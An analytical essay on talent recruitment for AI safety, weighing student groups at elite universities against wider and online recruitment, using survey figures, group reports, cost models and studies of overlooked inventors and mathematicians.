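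Harvard has a higher density of promising students, but a recruiter who can get the right students to come forward might do just as well at the public university.

A commenter on the post thought an SAT score of 1510 was too low a bar. Of about 40 people the commenter knew who had reached an olympiad training camp or the final of a research contest, all but one or two went to top-ten universities. This sample includes only one person's acquaintances, but the SAT is poor at separating the very best students from the merely excellent.

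Other comments on the post counted prizewinners. Of 32 recent winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, six had been undergraduates at a top-ten American university, three at Oxford or Cambridge, and 23 elsewhere. Only one of the 22 mathematicians who won the Fields Medal from 2002 to 2022 had been an undergraduate in the United States, at Harvard. The other 21 hardly came from obscure places, though. Five had studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris, which has a highly competitive entrance exam but is not on Rose's list.

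Students at the top universities still had much better odds. Of the 22 Turing winners who studied in the United States, 27% had been at a top-ten university. The eight Ivy League universities enrolled less than 1% of American undergraduates in autumn 2022 (Pardue, 2024), and the top ten are about as small, so their students were tens of times as likely to win as other American students. The winners were undergraduates decades ago, and talent may have become more concentrated since.

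### What a group costs to run

A student group needs an organiser, a room and a reading list however many able students are on campus, so it seems sensible to start groups where each one will reach the most such students. HAIST and MAIA's *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how about 15 students who read papers together became two large organisations within three months, with several organisers working nearly full-time.

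But fixed costs can also favour large universities. Lemien (2022) calculated in *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?* that eight groups in the Ivy League could reach about 63,000 undergraduates, while eight groups at the largest universities in the American top 50 could reach 287,000. That is 4.6 times as many, so the Ivy League groups would find more able and interested students only if their undergraduates were more than 4.6 times as likely to be both.

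Marcel D, who had started a group at the University of Mississippi, replied that they probably were, and guessed the ratio to most middle-ranking universities was between 5 and 20. Marcel D had spent five to ten hours a week on the group for most of a semester, spoken to classes with 150 to 200 students in total and offered free pizza. Nobody stayed on as a co-organiser, and attendance fell in the second semester. Marcel D also doubted that a group on a campus five times the size would reach five times as many people, because more clubs would compete for their attention.

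This is useful experience, but Mississippi is not one of Lemien's eight universities, which are much harder to get into. The pandemic also began soon after the group started, and Marcel D admits to possibly having been a poor organiser.

Georgia Tech, a large technical university outside Rose's top 15, is a better test. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reports that more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time roles in 2025–26, at places such as MATS, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The group calls this an outlier year. In the autumn it had 150 applications for its technical introductory course and took about 58 people, and it thinks it missed several great applicants because it had too few organisers. At least on this campus, the group was short of organisers rather than good students. The courses also served people well beyond the campus, since about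 half of the 58 took part online and 13 weren't students.

Results elsewhere have been more modest. The group at the University of British Columbia, also outside the top 15, attracted strong interest, but only about seven former participants now work in AI safety, according to UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. One of the group's founders had expected more.

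### If a few people do most of the work

Supporters of recruiting at prestigious campuses often argue that the most talented people matter more than average ones. *On Elitism in EA* suggests that they can have several orders of magnitude more impact than the median person. A commenter on *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?* writes that median research in philosophy has very little value, and presumes that funders think the same of median AI safety research.

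If that is right, the number of exceptional students on a campus matters more than the number of good ones, and a modest difference in average ability can greatly change how many students are exceptional. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 students attend selective universities and 100,000 attend others. Suppose also that research ability follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but the average is one standard deviation higher at the selective universities.

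| Students at least this far above the other universities' average | Selective universities | Other universities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1,587 | 2,275 |
| 3 standard deviations | 228 | 135 |
| 3 standard deviations, if the averages differ by only half a standard deviation | 62 | 135 |

Most of the good students are at other universities, but the selective universities have most of the exceptional ones. The result for exceptional students depends heavily on the assumed difference in average research ability. Admissions officers select for school grades and test scores, which are only partly related to research ability. If that cuts the difference to half a standard deviation, as in the last row, most of the exceptional students are at other universities too.

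It's also hard to tell who is exceptional. The senior researcher who rated 60 newcomers had not identified the two best. If nobody can recognise such people early, a recruiter has to reach many ordinary candidates to find one, wherever they study. And if one person can be worth a hundred others, overlooking that person because of their university is a very serious mistake.

### How contacts compound

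One recruit can bring in others. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes Adam Kaufman, who joined a reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat, he talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Kaufman then did MATS at Redwood and has worked there since. Another Harvard student, Gabriel Wu, became the group's director after the older members graduated, and now does alignment work at OpenAI.

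A campus group can also stop recruiting when its members graduate. Several members of Stanford's effective altruism group in 2015 went on to prominent roles. The next year the group went quiet as people graduated, and for a few years it had one active member and drew nobody new deeply into the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism thinks the movement probably missed out on several people of the same calibre.

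Stanford's students were presumably as able in 2017 as in 2015, so the difference came from the group. This supports investing in groups, but it supports investing only in famous universities less strongly, because contacts can build up anywhere. At Georgia Tech, an organiser had dinner with a student called Parv, who was helping to run the group within about a week. Parv later did the Astra Fellowship and is now METR's chief of staff. Parv and the same organiser also met another student, Glenn, to hear about his research. Glenn is now on a MATS extension and is starting an organisation.

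Compounding also exaggerates early differences. If two campuses have equally able students but one gets a group five years earlier, that campus's alumni will fill more of the field's jobs, and funders may conclude that its students were better.

### Four universities in the 2020 survey

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at elite universities. The survey also asked what had helped people do more good, and respondents mentioned effective altruism groups most often. Rose converted the answers into impact points based on how much each respondent said a group had helped. The weighted version of the points also uses the weights that advisers gave each person's career.

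| Groups | Share of all groups' impact points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Rose summarises these results as 65–75% for all university groups and 40–55% for the four universities. Both are shares of the impact of all groups, including city groups such as the one in London, so they do not show that half of the respondents, let alone half of all AI safety researchers, came through four campuses. The points also reflect respondents' own accounts of what helped them, and a fair number had founded or run the groups they credited.

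The results support campus focus less strongly than they first appear to, because the four universities account for about four fifths of the top 15's points, or nearly nine tenths after weighting. The other 11 universities on the list, which include MIT, Yale and Princeton, got only 12% of all points (8% weighted). University groups outside the top 15 got 8% of the points but 15% after weighting, with Berkeley accounting for about four of those 15 percentage points. If able students were the main reason for a group's success, the other 11 universities in the top 15 should have done far better.

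The groups' ages are one explanation. Rose warns that those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had existed much longer, while some others in the top 15 didn't begin until 2016 or later. A group founded in 2017 had only three years to influence anyone who could appear in the survey.

Money and attention may be another. Rose gives no funding figures, so the survey can't show how much money mattered. Around the time of the survey, though, CEA was giving extra help to 19 groups, most at famous universities, and chose them mainly because those universities had produced many influential graduates. Its paid posts for organisers grew out of a grants programme specifically for such universities, according to *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*.

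A later pilot suggests that such help makes a difference. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (Joris, McCurdy and Dial, 2024) describes earlier mentoring and a planning retreat for organisers at ten universities, including Harvard, Oxford and Berkeley. Joris P reports in *Joris P's Quick takes* that applications to these groups' introductory courses rose from an average of 14 to 32 in a year. The universities were the same in both years, so their students' ability can't explain the rise. However, two of the groups had started from zero, and without figures for similar groups that got no extra help, we can't rule out that some of the increase would have happened anyway.

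### Who would have come anyway

Students at famous universities have many ways to hear about AI safety, so recruiters there may be claiming credit for people who were already heading into the field. Neel Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found LessWrong at 14, years before going to Cambridge. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner.

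CEA accepted this point when it launched its campus programme. It thought a top campus produced around eight to ten people a year who would go on to highly valuable careers, but expected the benefit to be several times smaller after allowing for what those people would have done anyway. If it is four times smaller, each campus adds only about two people a year.

The reply is that interest in a problem doesn't necessarily lead to working on it. Nanda had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Kaufman says that without the Harvard group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Banks and consultancies recruit hard at these universities, so a student who has read about AI safety may well do nothing about it unless somebody suggests a next step. But a funder picked these stories, so we can't judge from them how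 common such cases are.

An able student in Dakar is less likely than one at a prestigious campus to have an offer from Jane Street or friends who talk about AI safety. A recruiter would therefore probably make more difference to the Dakar student's chance of entering the field, provided the recruiter could find the student and an employer would hire them.

Joris, who runs CEA's university team, thinks most of the talented people he would like to attract are not at the top universities. He still gives those universities extra attention because their graduates have outsized opportunities to shape the world. In 2024 his team spent about 20% of its time on the ten pilot universities and at least 30% on support for groups everywhere. His reason is stronger for future politicians and donors than for researchers, because attending a prestigious university doesn't make a researcher's experiments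 work better.

### Narrow intake, narrow ideas

Recruiting from a few universities could also limit which ideas the field considers. Minh Nguyen, replying to Lemien, argues that people with different backgrounds are closer to different problems and may notice ones that others neglect. Family money may narrow the range of ideas further. *On Elitism in EA* considers it an advantage that students at top universities are often financially secure enough to take an unstable job, but this also means many have had similar lives.

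One commenter on the SAT comparison objected that the field should value a view for its merit, not for being different. People from different places also don't always bring different ideas. MATS applicants score higher if they rank AI risks in roughly the expected order, so a fellow from Warsaw may think much like one from Stanford. If so, recruiting on more campuses won't bring in more varied ideas unless selection changes too.

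It is reasonable to think that safety researchers from other universities choose different problems or challenge more assumptions, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do. Elite universities also admit students from all over the world, and some will have had less comfortable lives than students who attend an ordinary university near home.

### A worked example

The remaining objection is that people outside prestigious campuses may be cheaper to recruit because recruiters have hardly started looking for them. An invented example shows when this is true.

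Campus A has 1,000 able students, and recruiters have reached half of them. Other universities have another 4,000, and recruiters have reached 5% of them. One in ten of the students reached joins the field.

| | Campus A | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Able students | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Reached so far | 500 | 200 |
| Joined the field | 50 | 20 |
| Would join if recruiters reached the rest | 50 | 380 |

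Campus A has supplied 50 of the 70 recruits (71%), although 80% of the able students are elsewhere. Anyone who looked only at the recruits would think Campus A had most of the talent. The field is missing 380 potential researchers elsewhere.

That does not yet mean recruiters should leave Campus A, because finding able people costs money. The cost of each additional researcher is

*k* / (*a* × (1 − *r*) × *j* × *d*)

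Here *k* is the cost of contacting one student, *a* is the share of contacted students who are able, and *r* is the share of able students whom recruiters have already reached. *j* is the share of newly reached able students who join, and *d* is the share of those joiners who would not have joined otherwise.

Suppose that one in five of Campus A's 5,000 students is able, compared with one in 50 of the 200,000 students at the other universities. Suppose also that contacting a student costs $10, that one in ten able students joins when contacted, and, for now, that nobody would join without being contacted.

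| Situation | Campus A | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $1,000 | $5,263 |
| Recruiters have already reached 95% of Campus A's able students | $10,000 | $5,263 |
| Interested students elsewhere come forward, so one in ten of those contacted is able | $1,000 | $1,053 |
| The same, but half of Campus A's recruits and a tenth of those elsewhere would have joined anyway | $2,000 | $1,170 |

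At first, recruiting at Campus A costs about a fifth as much as recruiting elsewhere, even though most of the talent is elsewhere. It stays cheaper until recruiters have reached about 90% of its able students. Recruiters elsewhere can do better before then if they can attract able people without contacting everyone. An online course with open applications can do this, because students who aren't interested rarely apply. The same method would work at Campus A, which would restore some of its advantage.

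The best choice also depends on how many researchers a funder wants. Campus A has only 50 left to recruit, however little each one costs. A funder who wants ten more should recruit there, but one who wants 200 has to look elsewhere.

Online recruitment probably cost no more per additional person than campus recruitment, though the costs are hard to compare. CEA offered inexperienced campus staff in the United States starting salaries of $66,900 to $80,000. If one staff member added about two people a year, as the fourfold reduction implies, each additional person would cost $33,000 to $40,000 before rent and events. BlueDot's 2022 course cost roughly £7,500 to £15,000 per additional person. Both figures depend on guesses about what people would have done anyway, and the 2026 audit found no comparison groups that could replace those guesses.

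### Missed talent among inventors and mathematicians

Researchers in other fields have found better evidence that able people are missed. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patent and tax records for 1.2 million inventors in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from the poorer half. Differences in maths scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap.

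Much of the rest seems to come from whom children meet. Those who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors, usually in the same kind of technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if women around them did, but male inventors made no such difference. Better schools in those areas can't easily explain such specific patterns. Bell and colleagues estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families.

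This suggests that many capable people never consider AI safety work because they have never met anyone who does it. The estimate doesn't apply directly, because Bell and colleagues studied childhood. By the age of 20, some of the missing inventors will lack the mathematics they would need, and a university group can reach only those who have learned it.

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed people who had shown their ability as teenagers by competing in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants from poor countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than equally high-scoring contestants from rich countries, and received less than half as many citations. Some may have chosen well-paid jobs in engineering or finance, which would be a loss to mathematics without necessarily leaving them worse off.

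Agarwal and Gaule also found that Olympiad gold medallists were about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with PhDs from the ten best mathematics departments. In mathematics at least, a gold medal in a competition for teenagers from dozens of countries predicted exceptional achievement better than a PhD from an elite department did.

The Olympiad publishes its contestants' names, so a recruiter could find them for almost nothing without visiting any campus. In the worked example, nearly everyone contacted this way would be able, and looking elsewhere would become much cheaper than recruiting at Campus A. This method would still miss people whose schools never entered them for competitions, and a safety researcher needs more than brilliance at set problems. But programming contests, open-source software and published replications could help recruiters find people with other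 skills.

### When junior researchers are plentiful

All of these arguments depend on the field gaining whenever someone joins, which may no longer be true of junior researchers. By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships that year, roughly as many as work in the whole field. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of new people is lower, but the field still can't have jobs for most of them.

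A shortage of senior researchers to supervise juniors limits how many jobs more money can create. The 23 interviews MATS conducted in late 2025 suggest that AI tools have also made things harder for juniors. Experienced engineers notice when a model has written badly designed code, but juniors often accept it, and somebody then has to rewrite it. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

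If the number of jobs is fixed, a new recruit who gets one takes it from somebody else, and the field gains only the difference in ability between them. Suppose there are 70 jobs for the 70 recruits in the worked example, and recruiters bring in another 100 people from other universities who are equally able on average. Employers still hire 70 researchers, but can now choose them from 170 candidates. If they could rank everyone perfectly, the average ability of those hired would rise by about 0.95 standard deviations. If their judgements had a correlation of only 0.3 with ability, it would rise by about 0.28.

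Wider recruitment can therefore still help when jobs are scarce, but the benefit depends on how well employers and fellowships choose. It also leaves 100 people without the job they prepared for. If employers fall back on references from people they know, most of those 100 will be people from other universities, however good they are.

Because mentors are scarce, a professor or experienced engineer who can supervise five juniors may now be worth more than another five juniors. Student group events are unlikely to attract such people, but the groups can help by getting professors interested in AI safety. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an earlier account from Georgia Tech, reported that no professors there were actively interested in AI safety and that SPAR's places filled quickly. By 2026, at least six professors there had verbally agreed to contribute to a campus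 research centre for AI safety. Professors work at universities of every rank, and one who becomes interested can supervise students for decades.

The field also lacks generalists, who run programmes, manage organisations and start new ones. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos argues that ambitious junior people could learn these jobs but apply for research fellowships instead because that path is more visible. Top grades in mathematics are weak evidence that someone can run an organisation, so a university's selectivity should predict performance in these jobs less well than in research.

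Kairos nevertheless plans to use part of its $50 million to start more student groups at top universities, because the most promising students now begin useful work much sooner than it had expected. Its programme for group organisers has already grown from 15 people a semester to more than 100. It also wants to pay regional organisers to support many groups each, which would spread the fixed costs and make groups at smaller campuses more affordable. The effect on students outside elite universities will depend largely on how Kairos divides the money between these two plans, and it has not announced the split.
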